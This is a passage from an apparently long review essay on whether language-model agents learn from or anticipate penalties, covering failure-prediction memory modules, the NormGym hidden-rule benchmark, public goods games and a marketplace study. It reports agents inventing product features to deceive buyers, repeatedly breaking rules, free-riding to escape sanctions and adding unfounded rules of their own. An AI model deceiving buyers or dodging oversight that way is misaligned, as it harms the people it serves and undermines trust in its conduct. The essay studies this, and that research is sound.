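In another case, the agent had to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ for a quadratic $ax^2 + bx + c$ whose value stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The correct answer is 17. CoMem's warnings mentioned extreme values inside the interval, but its agent first answered 8. In its reflection, the agent attributed the error to checking only the endpoints, and it then corrected the answer. ParamMem's agent reached 17 without any recorded reflection, so it apparently solved the problem on its first attempt, using a module that had never been given a recorded failure.

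A prediction that fails to prevent a mistake can still be useful afterwards. Shen and colleagues argue that varied lists lead the agent to consider explanations it would otherwise overlook. This is plausible, since Bai and colleagues also found that agents do worse when they stick to one explanation of a failure. If so, CoMem helps agents repair mistakes after making them, but doesn't necessarily help them avoid mistakes.

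PreFlect provides better evidence on this point. Its agent gives one final answer per question and isn't told during the test whether it is correct, so its lead can't come from learning that an earlier answer was wrong.

### Memory or general knowledge?

A language model has read countless descriptions of how programs, calculations and searches go wrong. It may therefore be able to predict a failure without any record of one. If $S$ is the success rate on a first attempt, the total benefit of a warning system has two parts:

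$$\underbrace{S_{\text{recorded}} - S_{\text{general}}}_{\text{memory}} \;+\; \underbrace{S_{\text{general}} - S_{\text{none}}}_{\text{prior knowledge}}$$

Here $S_{\text{recorded}}$ is the rate with warnings based on recorded failures, $S_{\text{general}}$ the rate with warnings the model writes from the task alone, and $S_{\text{none}}$ the rate with no warnings. Suppose the office agent completes 50 percent of its jobs without breaking a rule when it has no warnings, 70 percent with a list of likely pitfalls it writes from the task alone, and 75 percent with a list based on past penalties. Then 20 of the 25 percentage points gained would come from warnings the model can write without any record of failures.

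ParamMem comes close to measuring the middle term, though not for first attempts. Yao and colleagues trained its module on lists of likely mistakes that a language model had written from task descriptions. An agent running Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.22 percent of HumanEval problems with Reflexion and 82.93 percent with the module added. When Llama itself wrote the training lists, the agent solved 78.05 percent. Predicted mistakes can evidently help even when there is no record of the agent making them.

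DoT-Bank, ParamMem and CoMem are so similar that the differences between their scores give a rough idea of what each kind of warning adds. These scores are averages for Qwen3-8B on the maths and programming sets. They leave out the factual questions, where ParamMem's module breaks the question into parts instead of predicting mistakes.

| Test sets | DoT-Bank (no warnings) | ParamMem (general warnings) | CoMem (warnings based on failures) |
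|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench | 77.4 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, OlympiadBench, BigCodeBench-Hard | 43.5 | 47.5 | 51.1 |

On the first group, general warnings added 3.9 points and recorded failures another 1.9. On the less familiar tasks, the gains were 4.0 and 3.6 points. Recorded failures therefore seem to add something to the model's general knowledge. But the two modules were also trained differently, so the records may not account for the whole difference.

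Two further results suggest that memory contributes less than it first appears. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers kept the same bank of failures but trained the module on only 1,000 examples. The HumanEval+ score fell from 95.30 to 90.80 percent, below ParamMem's 92.02, so access to the records was not enough to beat ParamMem. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote the warnings for a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B. CoMem and ParamMem did about equally well, possibly because the larger model already avoided many of the predicted mistakes.

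Shen and colleagues ran the module with and without training, and with and without retrieved failures, but they measured only how much its lists varied. CoMem's lists varied most by nearly every measure, which doesn't make them more accurate. A better test would replace the retrieved pair with failures from an unrelated task and compare success on the first attempt. If the agent did just as well, the module would be drawing on general knowledge rather than the retrieved failures.

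PreFlect raises a similar question. Removing its stored errors lowered the score by 13 questions, but it also left the reflector without a clear checklist. Wang, Cao and colleagues didn't test a checklist written by someone who hadn't read any trajectories.

They may have supplied much of the checklist themselves. Their instructions for diagnosing failures gave two examples of errors: ignoring a date limit in the question, and failing to switch tools when the current one can't open a webpage. Two of the three final error types closely resemble these examples and account for about 98 percent of the errors the reflector flagged on GAIA. The trajectories might have led to the same types without these examples, but the human contribution could be larger than the deletion of one category at the end.

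### Predicting a penalty

Both systems predict task failures, and neither experiment includes a sanction. Wang, Cao and colleagues mention accidentally deleting an important file as a reason to reflect in advance, because reflecting later can't undo it. But their test questions only require finding information, so a bad step usually only wastes time.

PreFlect might also miss this kind of mistake. An office agent could plan to find the largest old files and remove them. The plan doesn't mention the budget sheet, so the reflector would have to anticipate that one of those files might be shared. The researchers deleted the category of poor search queries for a similar reason, since plans are too general to show individual actions. To avoid sanctions, a check immediately before each deletion would be safer, provided that the agent waits for the result, unlike the agent in *Devil's Advocate*.

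The balance between memory and prior knowledge could also be different for sanctions. A model can probably guess without any record that people object to losing their files, but not that this particular administrator deducts points for compressing videos during office hours. Recorded penalties should therefore matter most for local or arbitrary rules, where general knowledge helps little.

Such rules also change, which could be a problem for CoMem. The model that performs the task stays frozen, but part of what the system has learned is in the weights of the trained module. If the administrator drops the rule about videos, deleting the recorded penalty from the bank might not stop the module from predicting it.

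## NormGym: learning from one's own sanctions and from those of others

An agent that follows an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on compressing videos during office hours, must have learned it from its own penalties, from watching others or from being told. Researchers who study how agents learn rules therefore often use arbitrary ones.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a language-model agent in a simulated community that has a hidden rule. The newcomer pursues its own goals and loses points whenever it breaks the rule. It can also watch other agents break the rule and be punished for it. NormGym is one of the few experiments with a written memory that involve real sanctions, and it allows a comparison between an agent's own punishment and the punishment of others. General deterrence depends partly on the punishment of others.

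### Earlier work on arbitrary rules

The first experiments of this kind used reinforcement learning, so the agents learned through changes to their weights. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One type was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to work, after which every berry was worth only 1 point. Without any rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries.

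In a second version, eating the poisonous berry changed the colour that other agents saw an agent as, and they could then fire a beam at it. A hit took 35 points from the marked agent and gave the shooter 15. The agents learned first to punish and then to avoid the poisonous berry. A third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" reduced poisoning further and raised the group's total reward in the middle of training, probably because it gave the agents more practice with punishment. Each agent learned only from its own rewards, so a punishment it only witnessed had no direct effect on its learning.

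In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn from each other's punishments as well as their own. Each agent had a classifier, trained on every sanction in the group, that predicted which behaviour the group would punish. The agent also earned a bonus for punishing in line with this prediction. Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in two games. The benefit was smaller when the classifier learned only from sanctions the agent had come across itself. A shared record of other agents' punishments can therefore be useful, but the training took hundreds of millions of steps, while the newcomer in NormGym has only 200.

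### A café with a forbidden door

NormGym takes place on small grids laid out as ten public places, including a café, a bank and a library. Each grid contains six to ten agents, whose shirt colours show which of three social groups they belong to. At every step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or waits. The newcomer has two goals in a fixed order, such as taking a seat and then leaving.

The 50 hidden rules concern where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they must queue, and who may use a shared area, door or seat. One rule allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and another requires a zigzag queue. Breaking a rule is always physically possible. An agent that does so gets a red cross for one step, which everyone can see, and loses 20 points. Its reward for each step is

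$$R = 10\,G - 0.1 - 5\,C - 20\,V$$

where $G$ is 1 if the agent completes a goal, $C$ is 1 if it causes a collision, and $V$ is 1 if it breaks the rule. Otherwise each is 0.

Take the rule that no agent may leave through the bottom door. The newcomer has to sit at the bottom right and then leave through any door, and the bottom door is the closest. Suppose it needs 12 steps to reach the seat, and from there 6 steps to the bottom door or 14 to the right door. The two routes earn

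$$\text{bottom door: } 20 - 1.8 - 20 = -1.8 \qquad \text{right door: } 20 - 2.6 = 17.4$$

Breaking the rule saves the agent 0.8 points but brings a 20-point sanction. By Lochner's formula, breaking it would be worthwhile only if the agent put the chance of a sanction below 4 percent, but in NormGym a sanction is certain. An agent that knows the rule therefore has almost no reason to break it, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the agent has discovered the rule.

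The test prompt also tells the agent that its goal is to comply with the rule it has learned. A compliant agent may be following this instruction, so a good score doesn't show that the penalty deterred it.

### What the agent carries into the test

The learning phase lasts 200 steps and takes place in the café. Most of the other agents keep to the rule, but at least one ignores it. When the newcomer has finished its goals, another newcomer takes over its memory, which has three parts:

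- the last ten steps, with everyone's positions, the newcomer's action and reasoning, and whether it received a sanction
- up to five older steps at which it received a sanction
- its current belief about the rule, with a confidence between 0 and 1, which it can rewrite at every step

Only the belief and its confidence carry over to the test, and the agent can no longer change the belief. The agent plays three new trials in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. In each trial, the shortest route to the goals breaks the rule. A planning program that ignored the rule never succeeded without a violation, which gives a baseline similar to that of an agent with no memory.

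Like a stored reflection, the belief is a text that a frozen model writes from experience and reads before acting. But it describes what a community permits rather than why one trial failed, and it can draw on other agents' behaviour. Each new version replaces the last, so the agent has no older entry to fall back on if the final version is wrong. The confidence figure is useful because it lets the agent mark a lesson as provisional.

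### Results in familiar and unfamiliar places

The table gives the percentage of test trials with joint success, meaning that the agent reached both goals and never broke the rule. The four columns for types of rule refer to the café.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Queues | Shared resources | All, café | All, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
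| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Humans (best per rule) | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

Four smaller open models scored at most 4 percent across all the rules, in the café and in new places. Opus 5 nearly always reached its goals, so most of its failures were violations. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the prompt contained the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it.

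The human figure is less impressive than it looks. Fifty people attempted two rules each, from a set of 25, which makes four people per rule on average, and only the best performance on each rule counted. If every person had a 41 percent chance of success, the best of four would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.59^4 \approx 0.88$$

This would match the reported result even though the typical person did worse than Opus 5. Li and colleagues included the human test to check that the tasks are solvable, and it is adequate for that.

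The agents did almost as well in a new place. Opus 5 succeeded in 77 of 150 trials in the bank, compared with 83 in the café. "Do not leave through the bottom door" also applies in a bank, whereas many of the reflections in other experiments named particular rooms and objects. But the rule was the same in both places, and the agent had probably been sanctioned for breaking it during the learning phase, so an agent that had learned nothing from other agents' sanctions could do equally well in the bank.

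Many final beliefs also contained rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's beliefs, 43 percent were unfounded additions and 29 percent repeated the general instructions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Unfounded rules seldom kept it from finishing its task.

Programs trained by reinforcement learning reacted to penalties much more crudely. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network separately on each rule for a million steps. Its task score in the café, which gives half credit for reaching one goal, was 100 percent without penalties for violations and collisions and 10.7 percent with them. With penalties, the network waited on more than half of its steps, and it waited through the whole of about a fifth of the trials. Joint success rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 percent,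 so the penalties suppressed activity far more than they taught the network the rule.

### Whose sanctions change the belief

To track the agents' learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each belief with the true rule at every step and score it from 1 to 7. About 70 percent of human checkers' ratings agreed with these scores, but the checkers saw the model's score and reasons before rating.

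The beliefs became more accurate mainly after the newcomer's own violations. They improved less after violations by others, and hardly at all after the newcomer saw others comply. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of the correct rule.

The newcomers kept breaking the rule throughout the learning phase. This may have been testing rather than a failure of deterrence, because the prompt made discovering the rule their goal, and breaking a suspected rule is one way to test it. Either way, they kept receiving evidence and made little use of it.

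From step 40 to step 96, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. Other agents made 173 such moves during that time without being sanctioned, but the model kept its belief until one of its own moves led to a penalty.

Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied on what they saw others do, or equally on that and on their own violations. These are self-reports, and nobody measured how participants' beliefs changed from step to step.

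### Is an agent's own sanction better evidence?

Part of this asymmetry would be reasonable even in a perfect learner. Suppose the newcomer knows that one of the three doors is off limits and considers each equally likely. A sanction at the bottom door raises the probability of the bottom-door rule from 1/3 to 1. If someone leaves through the left door without a sanction, this rules out only the left door:

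$$P(\text{bottom} \mid \text{left exit unpunished}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

An agent therefore learns less from one compliant act than from one sanction. Several compliant acts together can still be enough to identify the rule, since an unpunished exit through the right door would leave only the bottom door as a candidate. A small average change after each compliant act is expected, but 173 counterexamples should have had a larger combined effect.

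The difference between the agent's own sanctions and those of others is harder to justify. In the example, a sanction at the bottom door identifies the rule no matter who receives it. An agent can still learn more from its own acts, because it can choose the act it is most uncertain about. An agent that acts on its belief will also tend to be sanctioned where that belief is wrong, so its own sanctions often give it new information. A neighbour that ignores the rule may get ten red crosses at the same door, and the agent learns very little from the last nine.

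Li and colleagues compared the average change in belief after each kind of event, but they don't describe matching the events by how informative they were. One way to match them would be to record a newcomer's learning phase and show it to a second agent as someone else's experience. If the second agent learned less from the same moves and crosses, the difference couldn't be due to how informative the acts were.

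### What the written record leaves out

The asymmetry could also come from the way NormGym presents the evidence. When the newcomer receives a sanction, the program states this in the prompt, enters it in the record of the last ten steps, and can keep it afterwards in the list of older sanctions. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red cross in the picture of the current step. The program doesn't show old pictures again, and the record of recent steps lists other agents' positions but not their crosses. (The paper's overview mentions a lasting record of observed violations, but the printed prompts store only the newcomer's own.)

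To remember another agent's sanction, the model must notice a small mark in an image and mention it in its reasoning or its belief before the mark disappears. The written record also omits the other agents' shirt colours, which GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed to check its false belief about social groups against earlier steps. It could still have seen counterexamples in the current image, since there were about three per step.

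NormGym therefore can't show whether an LLM agent would learn as much from others' punishments as from its own if it could read about both as text.

The fine-tuning experiments point in the same direction. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, using four kinds of exercise:

| Training exercise | Joint success on new rules |
|---|---|
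| None | 0.0% |
| Pick the hidden rule from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the rule | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% |

The best result was seven successful trials out of 51. Even after training, the model's beliefs hardly changed when it saw others receive sanctions. Li and colleagues conclude that new training methods may be needed.

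But the model did learn the exercises themselves. Its accuracy in judging other agents' moves under new rules rose from 53.4 to 79.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. In this exercise, the prompt contained the history of a group of scripted agents, including their sanctions, and the model had no violations of its own to learn from. The new rules resembled those in training, which must have made the task easier. Still, a small model apparently learned to learn from other agents' punishments when it had a record of them. Much of this skill may have been useless in the full simulation, which provided no such record.

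Adding a line such as "the agent at the bottom door received a violation mark" to the newcomer's memory would show how much of the asymmetry is due to the record. Testing whether another agent's punishment can prevent a first offence would also require the newcomer to only watch during the learning phase, so that it enters the test without ever having been sanctioned. In the published experiment, most test trials probably come after the agent's own punishment, so they can't test this.

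### Other agents' behaviour in text

Experiments with group chats avoid the problem of small marks in images. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave models 38 conversations whose participants followed an unstated custom, such as answering bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, and asked them to write the next message. There were no sanctions, so the models could learn the custom only from others' compliance.

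With an ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5 followed the custom in 47.4 percent of the conversations. This rose to 81.6 percent when the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern might be relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 47.4 points to 84.2 percent, although another version of the same model judged the answers. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse with the hint. At least some models can therefore learn from compliance once a prompt draws their attention to it. The NormGym prompt already says there is a rule to discover, but it explains only the red crosses and doesn't mention that unpunished moves are also evidence.

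Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, studied longer chats in which the other participants reacted to breaches with criticism, mockery or silence. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or otherwise backed down within three turns after 84.3 percent of these reactions, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so after 57.6 percent. Models backed down more often after a direct rebuke (80.4 percent) than after mockery (61.4 percent), which suggests that they sometimes miss a sanction that isn't explicit. Backing down is a weaker result than lasting avoidance, because an agent can apologise and later repeat the breach.

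The same experiment provides some evidence that agents learn from others. The more often Opus 4.7 had seen others follow the custom before its own first breach, the smaller the share of its later actions that were breaches (rank correlation −0.33). The correlation was weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24) and absent for four open models. However, an agent that goes longer without a breach sees more examples, and it may go longer because the custom suits it. This could produce the correlation without any learning, although the open models should then show it too.

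Agents don't reliably learn a norm from a text record of past interactions alone. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer answered exam questions alongside two agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden convention, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Anyone else received the reply "No response." Agents with only a memory of the last ten debates rarely learned the convention, even when they ran on a Claude Sonnet model. They did much better when a separate module edited each message to fit the examples set by the others.

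The modules also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the model's description also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were quirks of individual agents. The debate contained evidence against these extra rules, since an agent without a given quirk still took part. When Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomers kept copying these habits. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in these modules, accuracy and compliance fell by more than half.

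GPT-5.6 Sol was less prone to this in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight rules that the model had already mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded in every trial on six of the rules. It did worse on the two that prohibited a door, and on one of these it inferred from the pauses that agents had to queue and give way to each other.

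## Penalties that are announced but never suffered

The newcomers in NormGym learned about the hidden rule mainly by breaking it. In the announcement test, the office agent has only a notice that installing software without approval will carry a ten-point penalty, and it has no past penalty to remember.

An agent without reflective memory can still respond to an announced penalty by drawing on what its model learned in training about rules and punishments. If it does, the same response from an agent with reflective memory is not evidence that reflections produce foresight. That evidence would have to come from a difference between the two agents' behaviour.

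### Raising the stated penalty

The simplest test is to change only the stated penalty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated people in *Law in Silico*. They generated 10,000 profiles from national statistics on age, income, education, religion and other traits, and had a language model choose what each person would do in a tempting situation. In one situation, the person could shoplift from a luxury store or take one of two legal options. The other two situations involved a bar fight and paid sex. The prompt could also include an impression of how severe the punishment was, from 0 (no consequences) to 5 (extremely severe).

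The model Qwen2.5-72B played residents of a developed country. All three offences became much more common when the prompt indicated that people rarely get into trouble for them, and less common as the punishment rose from minor penalties to years in prison. Each simulated person made a single decision and had no record of earlier punishments, so these changes were responses to the threat of punishment. The experiment doesn't show whether severity or probability mattered more, because the scale mixes them. For example, level 3 describes consequences that are both serious and likely.

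The model was also predicting how somebody else would react. Without any information about punishment, Qwen had 1.16 percent of the residents shoplift, close to the country's real rate of 1.35 thefts per 100 people. Wang and colleagues take such matches as a sign of realism. But the real rate counts recorded thefts per head of population, and the simulated rate is the share of people who steal when tempted once, so there is no obvious reason for the two to match. Llama 3.3 70B had 36 percent of people in another country commit the assault, where the recorded rate is 0.01 percent.

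In another simulation, *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians who were late for a meeting came to a red light just after someone else had jaywalked. Ordinary GPT-4o agents followed the jaywalker 58 percent of the time on the first day and 42 percent on the second, when a traffic officer stood nearby without giving instructions. The officer's presence may have implied a penalty that nobody had mentioned. However, these agents keep a memory, and there was no second day without an officer for comparison, so the first day's experience could also have changed their behaviour.

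Yehia and colleagues also tested agents of their own design, which rate the risk and legitimacy of a violation before deciding. These agents jaywalked 4 percent of the time without an officer present and 2 percent with one. The agents were prompted to treat a nearby officer as a risk, so their response is weaker evidence of foresight.

### One round of a public goods game

In a public goods game, players can lose their own points, and both the threat and the experience of punishment can influence them. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each token given, while the group gains 0.6.

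In the version with punishment, players then see what the others gave and can assign punishment points. Each point costs the punisher one token and the target three. Player $i$ ends the round with

$$20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j - s_i - 3r_i$$

where $g_i$ is the player's contribution, $s_i$ the number of points the player assigns and $r_i$ the number the player receives.

Suppose three players give 15 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The pot holds 45 tokens and pays 18 to each player, so the contributors have 23 tokens each and the fourth player has 38. If the fourth player had also given 15, all four would have 29, so the fourth player gained 9 tokens by free-riding.

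Each contributor now assigns two points to the free-rider. The contributors drop to 21 tokens, and the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 20, which is 9 fewer than it would have had by contributing. Three points in total would have cancelled the gain from free-riding, so a player who expects more than three points should contribute in the first round, before anyone has been punished.

First-round contributions are the best measure of the threat's effect, because contributions in later rounds can also reflect punishments the player has received.

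### Why punishment had no benefit in one study

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game for ten rounds with six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. The agents' contributions fell slightly when punishment was an option. In the earlier experiments on people that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

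| Model size (parameters) | Final round without punishment | Final round with punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

The contrast is partly due to different starting points. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' stayed level or rose, so the agents had no decline for punishment to prevent. None of the models could have matched the human gain of 12 tokens, because even the model with the lowest average, 8.01, could have risen by only 11.99. The models had room for a smaller gain, but none showed one.

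A bigger problem is that the agents may not have known about the punishment. Teo states that the paper's appendix reproduces every prompt, but none of the prompts for the contribution decision mentions a punishment stage, and the history in them lists only contributions and earnings. If the agents received these prompts in both versions of the game, they had no threat to respond to, and a past punishment could have appeared only as an unexplained loss.

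The agents also punished differently from people. With the models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who gave more tended to receive more punishment, so an agent trying to avoid punishment should have given less. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors. Teo warns that these patterns are unstable. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game.

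The program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the recorded amount of punishment is a lower bound. If the game used those zeros to calculate earnings, agents received less punishment than the others intended.

The results also vary with the sanction's name. The table uses "deduction", and Teo repeated the game with four of the models using "fee", "points" and "punishment". With these names included, contributions differ from those in the game without punishment by −6.6 to +0.5 tokens. Teo attributes the lower contributions to the sanction's cost rather than its name, but never varied the cost. For three of the four models, changing the name changed contributions more than adding the punishment stage under the name "deduction" did.

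Teo reports whom the agents punished in the first round but not how much they contributed in that round, so the results don't distinguish a response to a threat from a response to past penalties. This form of punishment didn't increase cooperation among these models, but a clear threat might still increase it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports much higher contributions in a version of the game where players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. The best conventional models chose the group with sanctions over 92.9 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, while people contributed 18.3. But the models mostly rewarded others, whereas people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, so the paper questions whether the models understand deterrence at all.

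Punishment would be rare if the threat of it were fully effective, but also if the agents would contribute without any threat, so its rarity doesn't settle that question. Removing the option to punish from the same group would help distinguish these cases. According to Yehia and colleagues' summary of the study, models trained in extended reasoning tended to choose the group without sanctions and free-ride there. If they chose it to escape punishment, they anticipated a penalty and avoided it without becoming more cooperative.

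### Stated costs in the diner's dilemma

In the diner's dilemma, a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. A diner who orders the expensive meal gets all the benefit but pays only part of the extra cost. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents running Llama 3 70B play this game ten times. Each agent's prompt contained a strategy. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them, and then cooperated. The others always ordered the cheap meal, and some of them also punished offenders.

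When no punishment costs were stated, reluctant cooperation took over. When the stated costs were 3 to the offender and 1 to the punisher, or 6 and 1, reluctant cooperation disappeared or dwindled, and strategies that include punishing others spread. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each condition only once for each of two starting groups.

At first sight, the agents seem to have responded to a higher stated penalty. But a formula decided whether an agent switched strategies. The program compared agent $A$ with a randomly chosen agent $B$, and $A$ adopted $B$'s strategy with probability

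$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are their payoffs. If $B$ is 3 points ahead, $A$ switches with a probability of 95 percent. If they are level, the probability is 50 percent. A higher penalty lowers the offenders' payoffs, so the formula moves them to another strategy even if the language model pays no attention to the threat.

The agents followed the instructions for their strategy, with complete accuracy when ordering meals, so a reluctant cooperator that changes its order after a punishment is carrying out its prompt. The study shows that past penalties can spread cooperation when a program makes agents copy successful strategies, but it provides little evidence that a model anticipates penalties.

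### Sellers with a reputation to lose

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested both announced and actual penalties on agents that write product listings for an online marketplace. Buyers prefer products with more attractive features, so the agents have an incentive to invent features. The fabrication rate is the share of an agent's added features that the product doesn't have.

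In the first experiment, the agents wrote listings with no earlier penalties to learn from. The researchers pressed them to beat the competition at all costs and added one of six honesty instructions. Without any honesty instruction, the four models' fabrication rates ranged from 82 to 99 percent. An instruction warning that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty lowered the rate to 48 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had much less effect on Gemma 3 27B (81 percent) and Llama 3.3 70B (72 percent).

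All six instructions required honesty, but only the warning substantially reduced fabrication. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini therefore seem to have responded to the threat as well as to the instruction. The warning also included a statement that false claims mislead buyers, so the threat may not explain the whole difference.

The second experiment used an actual penalty over six rounds. The platform doesn't know which claims are true, so it relies on complaints. After each round, it lowers a seller's reputation $r$, a number between 0 and 1, by

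$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

Here $D$ is the complaint rate and $c$ is the basic strength of the penalty. The threshold $\tau$, about 0.075, allows for mistaken complaints about honest sellers. The factor $\lambda$, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check them less carefully. At a complaint rate of 0.175, a seller with a reputation of 0.8 loses $0.388c$ in reputation, and one with a reputation of 0.2 loses $0.172c$. A lower reputation then leads to fewer sales.

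Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the agent. In version D, a program added a note to the prompt after the agent's reputation fell. At the same points, versions B and C received a general reminder to review their work.

| Version | Penalty | Added text | Change in fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | Baseline |
| B | No | General reminder | Almost none, compared with A |
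| C | Yes | General reminder | Almost none, compared with B |
| D | Yes | Note about the fall in reputation | 17 to 62 percentage points lower than B |

The figures for D are from runs where the note stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds. When the note appeared only after rounds in which their reputation fell, agents went back to inventing features once their reputation recovered.

Agents in Version C could see their own reputation and sales, received a reminder to reflect, and wrote a running policy note that they read in later rounds. The penalty still barely changed their behaviour, so their notes were not enough to make them learn from it.

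The researchers, not the agent, wrote the note in version D. They stated that reputation and sales fell after the agent's last change and ordered the agent to reverse it. In the longer-lasting note, they added that bringing the change back would reduce sales again. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest rather than compliance, because they fabricated freely when lying carried no penalty. But an agent that was only obeying the order to reverse its last change would behave the same way. The general reminder doesn't rule this out, because it contains no such order. A better control would be a note that describes the fall in reputation without recommending a response.

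In another version, agents were told in every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. Their fabrication rate stayed near 50 percent, compared with 6 to 31 percent with the note. Yang and colleagues infer that agents change their behavior only after experiencing a penalty, and that naming an incentive just changes what they say. Version C is evidence against this, because its agents experienced the penalty and hardly changed. The note's specific instruction is a more likely explanation for the lower rate.

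In this marketplace, the initial warning provides some evidence that at least two models responded to a threat. The later improvement came after a penalty was imposed, but could be due mainly to the instruction that the penalty triggered.

### Cost, instruction or imitation

An agent that heeds a threat may be weighing the expected penalty, following what it takes to be an instruction, or imitating how people respond to threats. Only the first is deterrence in the usual economic sense. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), deterrence predicts that compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and that the wording shouldn't matter. If the source of the rule matters more than the penalty, authority is a better explanation.

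The same paper cites a study that complicates the economic account even for people. Gneezy and Rustichini found that when daycare centres introduced a fine for late pickups, late pickups increased, because parents treated the fine as a price for being late. An agent might likewise read "installing software costs ten points" as a price and install the software, although "do not install software" would have stopped it.

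In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) are sceptical about applying deterrence theory to AI agents. They examined AI incidents from 2026 and found nothing that corresponds to classical deterrence, which requires the offender to anticipate a sanction. They argue that perceptual deterrence, which concerns beliefs about risk, fits only partly, and that the developer and the victims suffer the consequences of an incident rather than the agent. But they sampled only known incidents, so they would leave out any case where a threat prevented an incident.

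Lemieux and Abouzeid find a closer parallel in restrictive deterrence, where a sanction changes how someone offends rather than whether they do. They treat this as an analogy, since nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same in people and machines. The parallel still matters for measurement, because a threat could reduce the number of offences an administrator detects without reducing the number committed. Yang's experiment avoids this problem by comparing each listing with the product's true features.

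Small changes to the office agent's notice could help distinguish the three explanations. If, as with the deleted file, an unapproved installation saves effort worth 4 points and brings a 10-point penalty when detected, the agent benefits on average only if the chance of detection is below 40 percent.

| Change to the notice | Agent weighs costs | Agent follows instructions | Agent imitates people |
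|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of detection falls from 60 to 20 percent | Starts installing | Still holds back | Installs more often, if people would |
| "Do not install" becomes "installing costs ten points" | No change | May start installing | May treat the penalty as a price |
| The penalty becomes a year in prison | Ignores it, since it can't apply to an agent | Still holds back | Holds back, as a person would |

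No single row is decisive, because an agent could, for example, imitate a person who carefully weighs penalties against benefits. A better test would also vary the benefit. If the saved effort rises from 4 to 8 points, the chance of detection at which an agent that weighs the two changes its choice should rise from 40 to 80 percent. An agent that follows the wording of the notice should not react to the saved effort or the chance of detection.

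The existing experiments only partly distinguish the explanations. The simulated residents in *Law in Silico* responded to the stated punishment, but they could have been imitating people or weighing costs. Imitation is the more natural reading because the model was told to play a person. The drop in fabrication after Yang's warning is hard to explain by obedience alone, because the other five instructions also demanded honesty. But the researchers didn't vary the announced penalty's size or probability, so they can't tell whether the agents weighed it.

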